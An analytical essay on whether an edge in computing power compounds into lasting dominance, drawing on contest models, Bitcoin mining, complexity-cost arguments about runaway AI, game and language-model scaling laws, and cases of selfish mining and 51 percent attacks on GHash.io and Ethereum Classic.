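If total computing power doubled every year, B's share would fall to 10 percent in just under five years and to 1 percent in just under twelve. If the rewards increased the total by only 5 percent a year, B's share would take about 67 years to fall to 10 percent.

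B keeps winning occasionally, and its power keeps growing, roughly as the square root of A's. The model therefore leads to dominance but not monopoly. These results are averages, so B could still overtake A through early luck.

The lead grows much more slowly when each contest has more correct answers. With ten correct answers, a fivefold increase in total power would reduce B's share only to about 32 percent, compared with 20 percent with one correct answer.

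### Why Bitcoin is a poor example

Zeng and Zuo say that Bitcoin mining "perfectly matches" their contest. A miner varies parts of a short record called a block header and runs each version through a hash function, which turns it into a number that nobody can predict without calculating it. The header is valid if this number is below a target. The first miner to announce a valid header adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and collects the reward.

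The network keeps adjusting the difficulty, a figure that determines how rare valid headers are. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* put it at 145.09 trillion in November 2026. A header is valid with a probability of about 1/(2³² × difficulty), or one in 6.2 × 10²³. Miners can vary two parts of the header, a counter and a summary of the block's transactions, which together have 288 bits. This allows about 5 × 10⁸⁶ candidates, of which roughly 8 × 10⁶² are valid. With that many valid headers, a miner twice as large as its only rival would win with a probability about 10⁻⁶⁴ above two-thirds.

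Counting the candidates more narrowly doesn't change the conclusion. A miner that varied only 96 bits would still have about 8 × 10²⁸ candidates, and the whole network typically makes fewer than a hundred-thousandth as many checks before someone finds a valid header.

Miners also search different lists, because each one's block pays the reward to its own address, which makes its headers different from everyone else's. They therefore don't duplicate each other's work the way A and B do in the example with 100 candidates. After 25 seconds, A has ruled out half of that list and B a quarter, so half of B's next checks go to candidates that A has already ruled out, but only a quarter of A's go to candidates that B has ruled out. Each new Bitcoin header also has the same tiny chance of being valid however many others have failed, so a miner gains nothing from having ruled out more.

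*How fair is Bitcoin mining?* compared the number of blocks that mining pools won with their computing power. The correlation was between 0.877 and 0.991 for every pool, which the study calls strong evidence that winnings are proportional to computing power. But one pool, BTC.TOP, won fewer blocks than expected through most of the period and may have lost at least $680,625, the value of six blocks, in a single week. The study suggests investigating whether the cause is the time blocks take to spread through the network or strategic behaviour by miners. Either could favour some miners over others, but neither involves searching without replacement.

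### Tasks that the fastest player always wins

Bitcoin's puzzle is fair to small miners because it is progress-free, meaning that past effort doesn't bring a miner closer to success. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) lists this property as a requirement for any proof-of-work puzzle in a cryptocurrency, because mining would otherwise become centralised.

Many useful tasks are not progress-free. Suppose a prize goes to whoever first completes a calculation of a trillion steps, and everyone uses the same method. A company with 51 machines then beats a company with 49 every time, as long as the work divides equally well among the machines. A company with even a small advantage in computing power would win every prize, a much stronger effect than the one in Zeng and Zuo's model.

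*SNARKChain* (2025) addresses this problem in a design for a blockchain whose miners produce useful mathematical proofs. If miners had to complete a set amount of work, the strongest would always finish first and the others would have to keep starting over. The design therefore uses a lottery each time a miner adds a proof to its block, and the chance of winning depends only on the latest proof. Losing miners still waste some of their work. The design could reduce this waste by giving slightly better odds to miners who have done more in the current round, but this would bring back a small advantage for stronger miners.

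*On Replacing Cryptopuzzles with Useful Computation in Blockchain Proof-of-Work Protocols* (Merlina, Garrett and Vitenberg, 2024) reviews proposals to replace Bitcoin's puzzles with useful tasks, such as planning the shortest route through a set of cities or training neural networks. It finds that no proposed task or design has all the properties needed to replace the puzzles completely. Because useful tasks often lack properties that Bitcoin's puzzle has, proportional returns in Bitcoin are weak evidence about races to do useful work.

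### Which research problems resemble the model

Zeng and Zuo suggest that the model also applies to tuning neural networks, choosing random seeds for reinforcement learning, working out protein structures and discovering drugs. A random seed is a number that determines the chance events in a training run. Choosing one resembles Bitcoin mining, because seeds are practically unlimited and researchers learn little about the next seed from a bad one. In tuning, researchers choose settings such as how quickly a network adjusts to new data. Many combinations may work well enough, and researchers can often use a failed one to decide which to try next.

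Protein structure fits the assumption of a single answer better, but not the assumption that players search blindly. One of the works Zeng and Zuo cite for this example is about predicting structures with a multiplayer online game. Drug discovery would come closest to the model if several companies secretly tested the same library of compounds and only one compound worked. It would fit less well if chemists could use early results to choose later tests.

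Learning does not always favour the larger company. If each failure also let a company rule out one similar candidate, A and B would both search twice as fast, and A would still win 75 percent of the time. If a company's methods improved with the number of tests it had run, the larger company would gain a further advantage because it runs more tests. If improvements came mainly from insight, the smaller company might make the breakthrough and overtake its rival.

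### Sharing failures and watching rivals

Sharing failed results would make returns proportional in the example with 100 candidates, because neither company would check a candidate that the other had ruled out. A would make two-thirds of all the checks and find the answer two-thirds of the time. The average contest would also shorten from 20.8 seconds to 16.7.

If a new contest began as soon as the last one ended, sharing failures would raise A's winnings from about 130 to 144 prizes an hour and B's from 43 to 72. A company that cares about its total winnings should therefore share, while one that wants to widen its lead over its rival should keep its failures secret.

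The time saved can also matter to everyone else. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (2016) studies identical searchers who cannot communicate but all want one of them to find the treasure as soon as possible. If three searchers open boxes in independent random orders, they find it on average only twice as fast as one searcher. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (2020) uses the search for a vaccine as its motivating example. Its main results ignore the searchers' costs when determining what is best for society, because the social impact of such a discovery may far outweigh them.

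But sharing discoveries can weaken the incentive to make them. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) examines a treasure-hunting game in which players decide how much they are willing to pay to search for a first treasure and for later ones. In simulations with artificial players, protecting initial discoveries raised the most that players should pay for the first search from 15 to 20 and lowered it for later searches from 25 to 20. The study predicts that profit-maximising players would make more discoveries with less effort under this protection.

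A weaker player can also gain by watching its rival. Zeng and Zuo assume that everyone searches in a random order, but game theorists have long studied searchers who choose where to look. *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)* (2026) traces work on races to find a target back to a 1986 paper by Nakai. Zeng and Zuo ignore this related literature, so their claim to be the first to derive winning probabilities from first principles needs qualifying.

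Suppose B learns the order in which A will check the 100 candidates. B can then check every second candidate on A's list just before A gets to it. A doesn't know this and keeps checking candidates that B has already ruled out. B wins about half the contests, although it has only half of A's computing power. A can prevent this by keeping its order secret, but it may be hard to hide the direction of a large research programme for long.

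### Second prizes and the cost of searching

Zeng and Zuo's model gives the whole reward to the winner, but the second company to develop a drug may still be able to sell it. If one-sixth of the reward goes to the runner-up, A's expected reward in the two-to-one contest falls from 75 percent to two-thirds. Reinvestment then leaves the average shares unchanged, and a larger second prize lets B catch up.

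Even a small second prize prevents B's share from falling towards zero. If the runner-up gets 10 percent of every reward, B's share declines on average until it reaches 20 percent. At that point B wins 12.5 percent of the contests and comes second in the rest, which gives it 20 percent of the rewards. Continued reinvestment then no longer widens A's four-to-one lead.

The model also treats searching as free once a player owns its machines. In *Search Contests* (2026), players pay for each attempt and can make as many as they like. They compete until their combined spending equals the prize on average. Each player's expected profit is then zero, which leaves nothing on average to spend on more machines, so the feedback loop never starts. But all players in that model pay the same amount per attempt, and a company with cheaper electricity might still make a profit to reinvest.

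## Problems whose cost rises steeply with size

In Zeng and Zuo's contest, every player works on the same problem. In many fields, players can instead choose how large a problem to attempt, such as how many cities to include in a delivery route. More computing power lets a player attempt a larger problem, but how much larger depends on how quickly the required computation grows with size.

Suppose company B can just solve problems of size 50 in the time available. The table shows the largest problem that company A could solve in the same time with more computing power than B:

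| Cost of a problem of size *n* | 2 times B's power | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 50,000,000 |
| *n*² | 70 | 158 | 1,581 | 50,000 |
| *n*³ | 62 | 107 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 51 | 53 | 59 | 69 |

If the cost is *n*³, ten times the computing power multiplies *n* by about 2.15. If both companies' computing power grows at the same rate, A can always solve problems about twice as large as B can. If the cost is 2ⁿ, ten times the computing power only adds about 3.3 to *n*. A's lead is then nearly 7 percent when B can solve problems of size 50, but less than 1 percent when B can solve problems of size 500.

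### Predicting a rival

Takahashi, who first published his argument in Japanese in 2018, applies this reasoning to agents that try to outguess each other and control roughly similar amounts of matter and energy. To gain an advantage, an agent has to predict further ahead than the time its rivals take to react and its own signals take to arrive. Because the computing power needed rises steeply the further ahead an agent predicts, Takahashi concludes that a slightly better predictor can't count on beating its rivals and would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of an advantage.

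Each extra turn that a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of move sequences it has to examine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game in which each player has 10 possible moves per turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 sequences, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million. A program with a hundred times as much computing power can therefore look only two turns further ahead, unless it can tell which moves to ignore.

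Takahashi's argument has two weaknesses. He says that polynomial and exponential costs both generally give "only logarithmic utility", but this is true only of exponential costs. If the cost is *n*³, a millionfold lead in computing power lets an agent take a hundred times as many variables into account, far more than logarithmic growth would allow. He also assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances between competitors even out. The complexity argument explains why a small lead isn't immediately decisive, but his claim that rivals will eventually catch up depends on those assumptions.

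A mathematical model in *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) gives Takahashi limited support. Two players each commit to a list of moves that repeats forever, and the player with more computing power has a longer list. If the lists have 100 and 101 moves, every move on one list eventually meets every move on the other equally often, so neither player can exploit the order of the other's moves. A stable outcome, in which neither player gains by changing its list, can therefore exist when one player has slightly more computing power. But the model requires each player to use its full power. If players may choose shorter lists, the stable outcome disappears in a simple matching game, because a player can copy the length of its rival's list and line up its own moves against its rival's.

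### Distance

Takahashi's other limit is the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An agent that has to respond to an event within a millisecond can only use machines within 150 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back. Suppose A has 20 identical data centres spread around the world and B has one. If they compete to respond within a millisecond to an event near B's data centre, A can use at most one of its own, so its twentyfold lead gives it no advantage.

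A could let each data centre act on its own, using predictions made in advance, but the data centres would then have trouble staying coordinated. Takahashi cites two results from computer science. The first is that when the connection between two sites fails, a system must either risk acting on outdated information or stop responding. The second is that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the machines will agree in finite time.

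He accepts that a system can usually get around these problems by waiting. Distance therefore matters in fast contests, such as defending a network during a cyberattack, but does little to reduce a lead in drug research, where a delay of a tenth of a second is irrelevant.

### Naam's argument against runaway AI

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam first argued in guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog that AI won't improve itself explosively, because the computation required rises steeply with the size of the problem. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question depends on a series of probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

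In an updated version of his post *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence rises with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, but that successor could manage only a 19 percent improvement. Each improvement factor is the square root of the one before (2, 1.41, 1.19, 1.09 and so on), so all the gains after the first AI would together only double its intelligence. If difficulty rose with the cube, the total gain would be only about 41 percent.

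Under this rule, each designer's success depends on how much smarter it is than the previous designer, so engineers who never got smarter could never improve a design. Naam's own example of the chip maker Intel suggests otherwise. He describes it as tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors, which then help to design the next generation. The time it took processors to double in performance stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that such a loop need not speed up, but not that it soon reaches a limit.

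A comment on the forum post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* argues that an AI trying to improve its own hardware and software might quickly run into diminishing returns, because laying out circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The commenter adds that the cases engineers meet in practice may be much easier than the worst ones.

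If Naam is right, self-improvement gives the first mover a limited boost, though even a doubling could matter in a close race. Whether research has such sharply diminishing returns is an empirical question.

### Which of Gwern's replies concern a lead

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, restates the argument as a chain of premises. Most of the tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, and agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than the others, earns only slightly more, and has little effect in the long run. Gwern rejects nearly every step. He is arguing against the claim that AI can't have large effects, so some of his replies have little to do with whether a leader can stay ahead of a rival AI.

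His replies about typical cases and approximate answers belong to this group. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, but people have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the best possible length. This shows that AI could be very useful even though the problem is formally classed as hard. But if good answers take little computation, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can find them too.

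The same applies when someone changes the problem. In Gwern's example, a warehouse owner puts barcodes on the floor because robots navigate less well than people. The barcodes make the robots much more useful, but any competitor can buy barcodes too.

Gwern also points out that complexity classes ignore constant factors, such as how fast the hardware runs or how well programmers have written the code. How much these factors affect relative advantage depends on how running time grows with problem size. If it grows as *n*³, a program that runs a thousand times as fast can solve problems ten times as large. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same speedup raises the largest solvable *n* by only about ten. Gwern's suggestion that a powerful agent can acquire more computers has the same limitation, and it favours the leader only if rivals can't acquire as many.

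His strongest reply for a first mover is that small differences can decide contests. A shipping company needs a great deal of computing power to remove the last 1 or 2 percent of waste from its routes, but the savings can matter because its profit may be only a few percent of its revenue. If it has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million, cutting costs by 1 percent adds $970,000 to its $3 million profit, which gives it almost a third more to reinvest.

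Gwern's chess example shows how an advantage in a single game grows over a match. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2,882 on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score. The chess program Komodo was rated 3,358 in 2016, which gives it an expected score of 94 percent in a game against Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, its chance of winning rises to about 99.8 percent. This calculation uses the expected score as the chance of winning each game and ignores draws, which are common in chess.

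Repetition can also magnify much smaller advantages. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each game wins 59 percent of five-game matches, 84 percent of 101-game matches and 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches. But this happens only because the winner of a match takes the whole prize. If each game had its own prize, the stronger player would win about 55 percent of the prizes, however many games they played. That share would keep growing only if each win improved the player's chances in the next game. This is what Gwern means by compounding, and it is again the premise of increasing returns, which a chess match doesn't establish.

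A small advantage can also grow within a single project. If a project has ten stages whose effects multiply, a company that does 10 percent better at each stage gets a final result about 2.6 times as good.

Gwern's broadest evidence comes from animals. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, and have transformed the planet even though extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. Elephants have about 267 billion neurons, but Gwern suggests that their large bodies use up much of this capacity, which is a reason not to treat neuron count as a measure of computing power for reasoning.

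### A prize just out of reach

When the computation required rises steeply with problem size, the leader can also win the whole prize. Suppose a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ operations to solve. B can solve problems up to size 50, and A, with twice as much computing power, can solve problems up to size 51. If designing a valuable drug requires solving a problem of size 51, A is certain to win the patent. If the chance of winning were proportional to computing power, B would have a one-third chance.

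B can solve the problem once its computing power has doubled. How long this takes depends on how fast B grows, not on how steeply the cost rises. The steepness determines how many prizes A can win that B can't yet. If there is one prize for each problem size, A has one to itself when the cost is 2ⁿ, twelve when it is *n*³, and fifty when it is proportional to *n*. Steeper costs leave the leader with fewer exclusive prizes, though a single one could be worth more than all the others.

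To reach size 52, A has to double its computing power as well. The patent alone can fund this only if it buys at least as much computing power as A already has. If every prize is that large, A can keep moving to the next size while B stays where it is. If the prizes are smaller, A has to wait for other income, which gives B time to catch up.

A rule that rewards only the best performer is even harsher. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to the AI model with the highest score. As models approach the maximum score, the difference between them may become tiny, but the better one still wins the contract. A rival could then overtake the leader with a little more computing power and win the whole contract.

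In science, exclusive access is sometimes brief. A comment under the forum post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* suggests that the first minds able to solve a new class of problems will find many that are easy and valuable. It adds that a discovery often becomes feasible only after several others have been made. That explains why separate groups sometimes publish the same long-sought result within a month of each other.

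### Encryption

When the work needed to solve a problem rises steeply with its size, the weaker party benefits if it can choose the size. Suppose B encrypts its messages with a key, a secret number that scrambles and unscrambles them. If the key has 128 bits, there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys. An attacker who tries a billion billion keys per second needs about 11 trillion years to try them all. An attacker with a thousand times as much computing power needs 11 billion years. If B adds ten bits to the key, the more powerful attacker needs slightly longer than the first attacker did with the original key, because ten extra bits multiply the number of possible keys by 1,024. B needs very little extra computation to use the longer key.

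B can choose a key so long that the difference between A's limit and B's doesn't matter. In the drug patent case, B couldn't change how hard the drug was to design, and that difficulty happened to lie between their limits.

The ten-bit figure assumes that A can do no better than try every key, but some encryption systems allow faster attacks. A can also store B's messages and decrypt them later, when it has more computing power. If A's power doubles every year, B needs about 30 extra bits from the start to keep a message secret for 30 more years.

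An attacker may not have to solve the problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables between data centres, used legal orders to obtain keys and inserted weaknesses into software. He concludes that mathematical difficulty is often one of the least important factors in a system's security. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that even a superintelligence might never break some codes, but doubts this would matter if it could destroy the computer and its owner instead.

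The difficulty of breaking encryption protects the weaker side's messages, but it can also help the leader. If A's lead depends on an unpublished method, strong encryption makes that method harder for B to steal, which can slow its spread.

### Proportional returns behind a logarithmic curve

Several studies have found that computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to improve steadily. In the data that Thompson and colleagues collected, each tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess, 246 more in Go, errors a third of a degree smaller in three-day weather forecasts, and a gain of 6.7 points out of 100 in the accuracy of predicted protein structures. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy used the steady rise in chess ratings over more than 30 years as evidence against an intelligence explosion.

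But Elo is itself a logarithmic scale, on which every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten. In the earlier contest formula, where an agent's odds are proportional to its computing power raised to an exponent *g*, *g* equals the Elo points gained per tenfold increase in computing power, divided by 400. For chess and Go, *g* is about 0.6, so returns diminish, but much more mildly than the word "logarithmic" suggests.

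In the board game Hex, an AI player's odds of winning are proportional to its computing power. Jones (2021) found in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that a player with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. If A draws 20 numbers and B draws 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so A wins two-thirds of the time.

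| Game | Exponent *g* | Expected score with twice the power | Expected score with ten times the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.61 | 60% | 80% |
| Go | 0.62 | 61% | 80% |
| Hex | 1 | 67% | 91% |

The figures for chess and Go come from historical programs whose methods improved along with their hardware, so they may not isolate the effect of computing power. Experiments with AI players trained in the same way give cleaner evidence. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that playing strength in Connect Four and Pentago rises with computing power according to a power law. They note that researchers sometimes overlooked such power laws because they used Elo ratings. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the work to Oware and checkers, where the power laws hold partly or fully.

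These results support Takahashi's claim that an agent needs overwhelming superiority to be sure of winning. A 99 percent chance of winning a game would require 99 times the opponent's computing power in Hex and about 2,000 times in chess, if the exponents hold at such large ratios. But a company that competes for many prizes doesn't have to be sure of winning each one. In a contest like Hex, reinvestment would preserve its expected share of the prizes, even though its Elo rating would rise only with the logarithm of its computing power.

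### Language models

The standard measure of a language model's performance is loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a formula in which the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵, where *C* is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power removes about 30 percent of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes roughly 90 times the computing power.

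They imagine two developers who both start with $1,000. The follower's budget stays the same, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold every year. Both benefit from hardware that becomes 1.4 times as cost-effective each year and algorithms that become 2.8 times as efficient. Their formula gives the following rounded results, with avoidable loss as a percentage of its starting value:

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Difference | Ratio |
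|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 53.0 | 29.3 | 23.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 34.7 | 12.9 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $336 million | 12.0 | 1.7 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 19 |

The difference between the losses peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although the leader is spending vastly more. With an older estimate of the exponent, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that models with small budgets will eventually be almost as good as the best ones. But the ratio between the losses keeps growing. A customer who cares about the difference will eventually see little reason to pay for the leader's model, while one who cares about the ratio will find it increasingly attractive.

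Fogelson and colleagues use the example of two software engineers to show why this matters. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. The success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so cheap models eventually serve this engineer almost as well as expensive ones. The other wants the AI to complete the longest possible task without help, and the length of a task has no obvious limit.

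A small drop in a model's error rate can make much longer tasks feasible. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of steps has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. If the error rate falls in proportion to loss, the length of task a model can handle grows as computing power raised to a small exponent, and doubling that length takes about 90 times as much computing power.

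Fogelson and colleagues also prove a more general result about two developers whose computing power grows exponentially at different rates. The gap between their models always closes on a performance measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. Logarithmic growth is too fast to meet this condition, so logarithmic returns don't guarantee that a follower will catch up. If the leader's computing power is always ten times the follower's, a logarithmic measure shows a constant gap, and if the ratio grows, the gap grows too.

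The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best AI models with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and found that the gap between their scores on a broad knowledge test narrowed considerably. When they used model size as a rough substitute for training computation, the gap was constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive. Both comparisons use a test with a maximum score, so neither can show whether the gap would close on longer or harder tasks.

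The post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* proposes that a tenfold increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, adds about 50 IQ points, a rough guess with a range of 25 to 100. One commenter objects that test designers choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, which would produce similar curves however fast AI improved. Even if the estimate is right, an IQ scale doesn't show what an extra 50 points would earn.

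Developers can also use more computing power at inference, when a model answers a question. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem and someone can check its answers, 10 independent attempts give it about a 10 percent chance and 100 attempts give it about 63 percent. Scores on a whole test rise more slowly because the problems left unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra inference brings sharply diminishing returns in the length of tasks that models can complete, and Jones found that playing strength in board games eventually levels off.

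These diminishing returns apply to extra computing power spent on a single task. A company with ten times as many chips can instead run ten times as many copies of the same model and do about ten times as much work. Its revenue is roughly proportional to its computing power if customers pay a fixed price per task, but rises more slowly if the extra supply lowers prices. Fogelson and colleagues leave this economic question to future research and expect the answer to vary between fields.

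## How large a stake is decisive

Premise 5 says that beyond some stake, the holder can keep its rivals out. Proposals for the size of that stake start at a third of the computing power in a race and go up to many times what any rival has:

| Stake | Where it applies | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| About a third | Proof-of-work ledgers | Earn more than its share by hiding blocks |
| More than half | Proof-of-work ledgers | Decide which transactions and miners the ledger accepts |
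| Orders of magnitude more than any rival | Competition between AI systems | Out-predict every rival |
| No fixed number | World politics | Dominate the world |

Sytsma's "decisive economic advantage" doesn't depend on a stake of any particular size, only on whether economic feedback keeps widening the lead.

### One rival or all of them

Suppose four companies hold 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent of the computing power. The largest has twice as much as the second-largest, but the other three together have one and a half times as much as it does. The two comparisons can differ enormously:

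| Holdings | Leader compared with its largest rival | Leader compared with all rivals together |
|---|---|---|
| 40% against three rivals with 20% each | 2 times | 0.67 times |
| 51% against one rival with 49% | 1.04 times | 1.04 times |
| 10% against 900 rivals with 0.1% each | 100 times | 0.11 times |
| 99% against one rival with 1% | 99 times | 99 times |

The second comparison matters if the rivals' computing power adds up. On a proof-of-work ledger it does so automatically, because all miners who follow the rules extend the same chain of blocks. Companies and states must first agree to work together. Each may prefer to leave resisting the leader to the others, and the leader can offer one of them a separate deal. A company with 40 percent of the computing power might therefore face no effective opposition, although a miner with 40 percent would lose to the other 60.

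In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) discusses the objection that one AI project could take over the world only if it had more power to innovate than everyone else combined. He concedes that no nation got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution, when power became concentrated in a few leading nations that kept each other in check. He later added a note that he had "made a big mistake" in his original argument, an analogy with historical cases.

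### A third of the mining power

Each block in a proof-of-work ledger refers to the one before it. If two miners find a block at about the same time, the chain splits into two branches, and everyone adopts whichever branch becomes longer. Miners earn nothing for blocks on the other branch. Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed in *Majority is not Enough* how a mining pool can exploit this rule with a strategy they call selfish mining.

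When the pool finds a block, it keeps the block secret and starts on the next one, while the other miners keep building on the last published block. If the pool finds a second block before the others find their first, it is two ahead. It can then wait until the others have almost caught up and publish its longer branch. Everyone switches to that branch, and the others' work on the shorter one is wasted.

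The pool takes a risk while it has only one secret block. If the others find a block at that point, the pool publishes its own immediately and the two blocks compete. Eyal and Sirer write γ for the fraction of the other miners who build on the pool's block. Selfish mining pays if the pool's share of the mining power is above (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ). The threshold is one-third if none of the others build on the pool's block, one-quarter if half do, and zero if all do.

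When γ is zero, a pool with 40 percent of the power gets 48 percent of the rewards. Of every 100 blocks that miners find, the pool finds 40 and the others find 60, but only about 34 of the pool's blocks and 36 of the others' end up in the ledger. At first the pool earns less than it would by mining honestly, 34 blocks instead of 40. It earns more only after the network automatically makes the puzzle easier, which restores the normal rate of new blocks.

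If α is the pool's share of the power, its share of the rewards is

*R* = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] / [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)]

which gives the following results:

| Pool's share of power | Share of rewards, γ = 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.5% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 43.6% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |
| 45% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| 49% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 91.4% |

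Bitcoin's puzzle doesn't produce increasing returns when everyone follows the rules, but above the threshold, each member of the pool earns more as the pool grows. Eyal and Sirer therefore expected profit-seeking miners to join until the pool had a majority. They argued that a well-connected pool could push γ close to one. They proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would set γ at one-half and raise the threshold to a quarter.

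A third of the mining power is decisive only if this recruitment succeeds. Until then, the other miners still add blocks, and they can leave the pool, change their software or refuse to join. Eyal and Sirer noted that some pools already had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's mining power in 2013, and at times more than a third.

### More than half

A miner who wants to rewrite the ledger has to build a secret branch that overtakes the public one. If the miner has a share *q* of the computing power, where *q* is less than half, and starts six blocks behind, its chance of ever drawing level is (*q*/(1 − *q*))⁶. This is 0.6 percent for a miner with 30 percent of the power and 8.8 percent for one with 40 percent. A miner with more than half the power is certain to succeed if it keeps going. With 51 percent, it gains an average of two blocks on the others for every 100 blocks found by all miners.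 It therefore needs an average of 300 blocks to make up six, which takes about two days in Bitcoin.

A miner with most of the computing power can ignore everyone else's blocks and collect every reward, so its share of the rewards can rise from 51 to 100 percent without any new machines. It can also keep chosen transactions out of the ledger, or spend the same coins twice by paying someone and then publishing a longer branch that omits the payment. The majority pools that can form in Zeng and Zuo's model would have the same control over a ledger.

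People disagree about how far this control goes. Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) suggested that a majority miner could change Bitcoin's rules and, for example, award itself a million new coins. A commenter replied that every user's software checks each block and rejects any that breaks the rules, however much computing power went into it. The post's author answered that a majority miner could still punish people who refused to accept new rules. According to the blog Hacking Distributed (2014), the miner can't take other people's coins but can block them from being spent, and so can charge whatever fee it likes.

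### GHash.io and Bitcoin

GHash.io was a Bitcoin mining pool that attracted members by charging no fees. Over 24 hours in January 2014, it found 42 percent of all blocks, and SiliconANGLE (2014) reported that miners were promising to leave. Soon afterwards, the pool's share was still 40 percent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014), the pool promised to stay below 40 percent but broke that promise in June.

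On 13 June, Hacking Distributed announced that GHash.io had reached 51 percent. It based this on 12 hours of mining, or 72 blocks, and argued that luck was an unlikely explanation over so many blocks. But a pool with 45 percent of the power would find at least 37 of 72 blocks in about one 12-hour period in six. The figure shows that GHash.io had close to half of the power, but not that it had more than half.

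The pool gained no visible advantage from its position. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) reported that nobody had observed suspicious activity. Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 11 percent in 12 hours and then recovered. According to CoinDesk's *Ghash.io*, the pool's operator reaffirmed that it would never attack Bitcoin, and in July it again committed to staying below 40 percent.

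The Princeton post gives two reasons why a pool in this position might not cheat. Cheating would destroy confidence in Bitcoin and the value of the pool's own income. At about $15,000 per block, half of all blocks brought in roughly $1.1 million a day before the pool paid its members. The pool also didn't own most of the machines. It coordinated miners who could take their computing power elsewhere, so it would have kept its majority only while they stayed.

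Neither reason is a guarantee. Hacking Distributed reported that GHash.io had already used its mining power, without a majority, to cancel losing bets at a gambling site that accepted unconfirmed payments. It also argued that mining machines become obsolete quickly, so an owner about to fall behind has little reason to protect Bitcoin's future.

Published pool shares can be misleading. A commenter on the Princeton post pointed out that someone with a majority of the mining power could hide it by splitting their machines among several pools, and that a few pools could coordinate in secret. *Mitigating 51% Attacks in Blockchain Systems Through Early Detection and Checkpoint-Based Defense* (Kebande, 2026) proposes an automatic warning when mining power becomes too concentrated, but the warning may miss concentration that miners deliberately hide.

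### Ethereum Classic

Attackers have rented a majority of the mining power of Ethereum Classic, a smaller cryptocurrency. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) estimates that an attack in January 2019 caused losses of $1.1 million. A falling price had reduced the network's total mining power, which made a majority cheaper to rent through marketplaces such as NiceHash.

Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs a larger attack on 31 July and 1 August 2020. The attacker withdrew 807,260 coins, worth about $5.6 million, from an exchange. It then rented mining power at double the usual price and began building a secret branch of the ledger in which the coins moved to wallets it controlled. On the public branch, it sent the same coins back to the exchange, which credited the deposits. After about 12 hours, the attacker published its longer branch,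 which erased the deposits. By then it had had hours to sell the credited balance and withdraw the proceeds.

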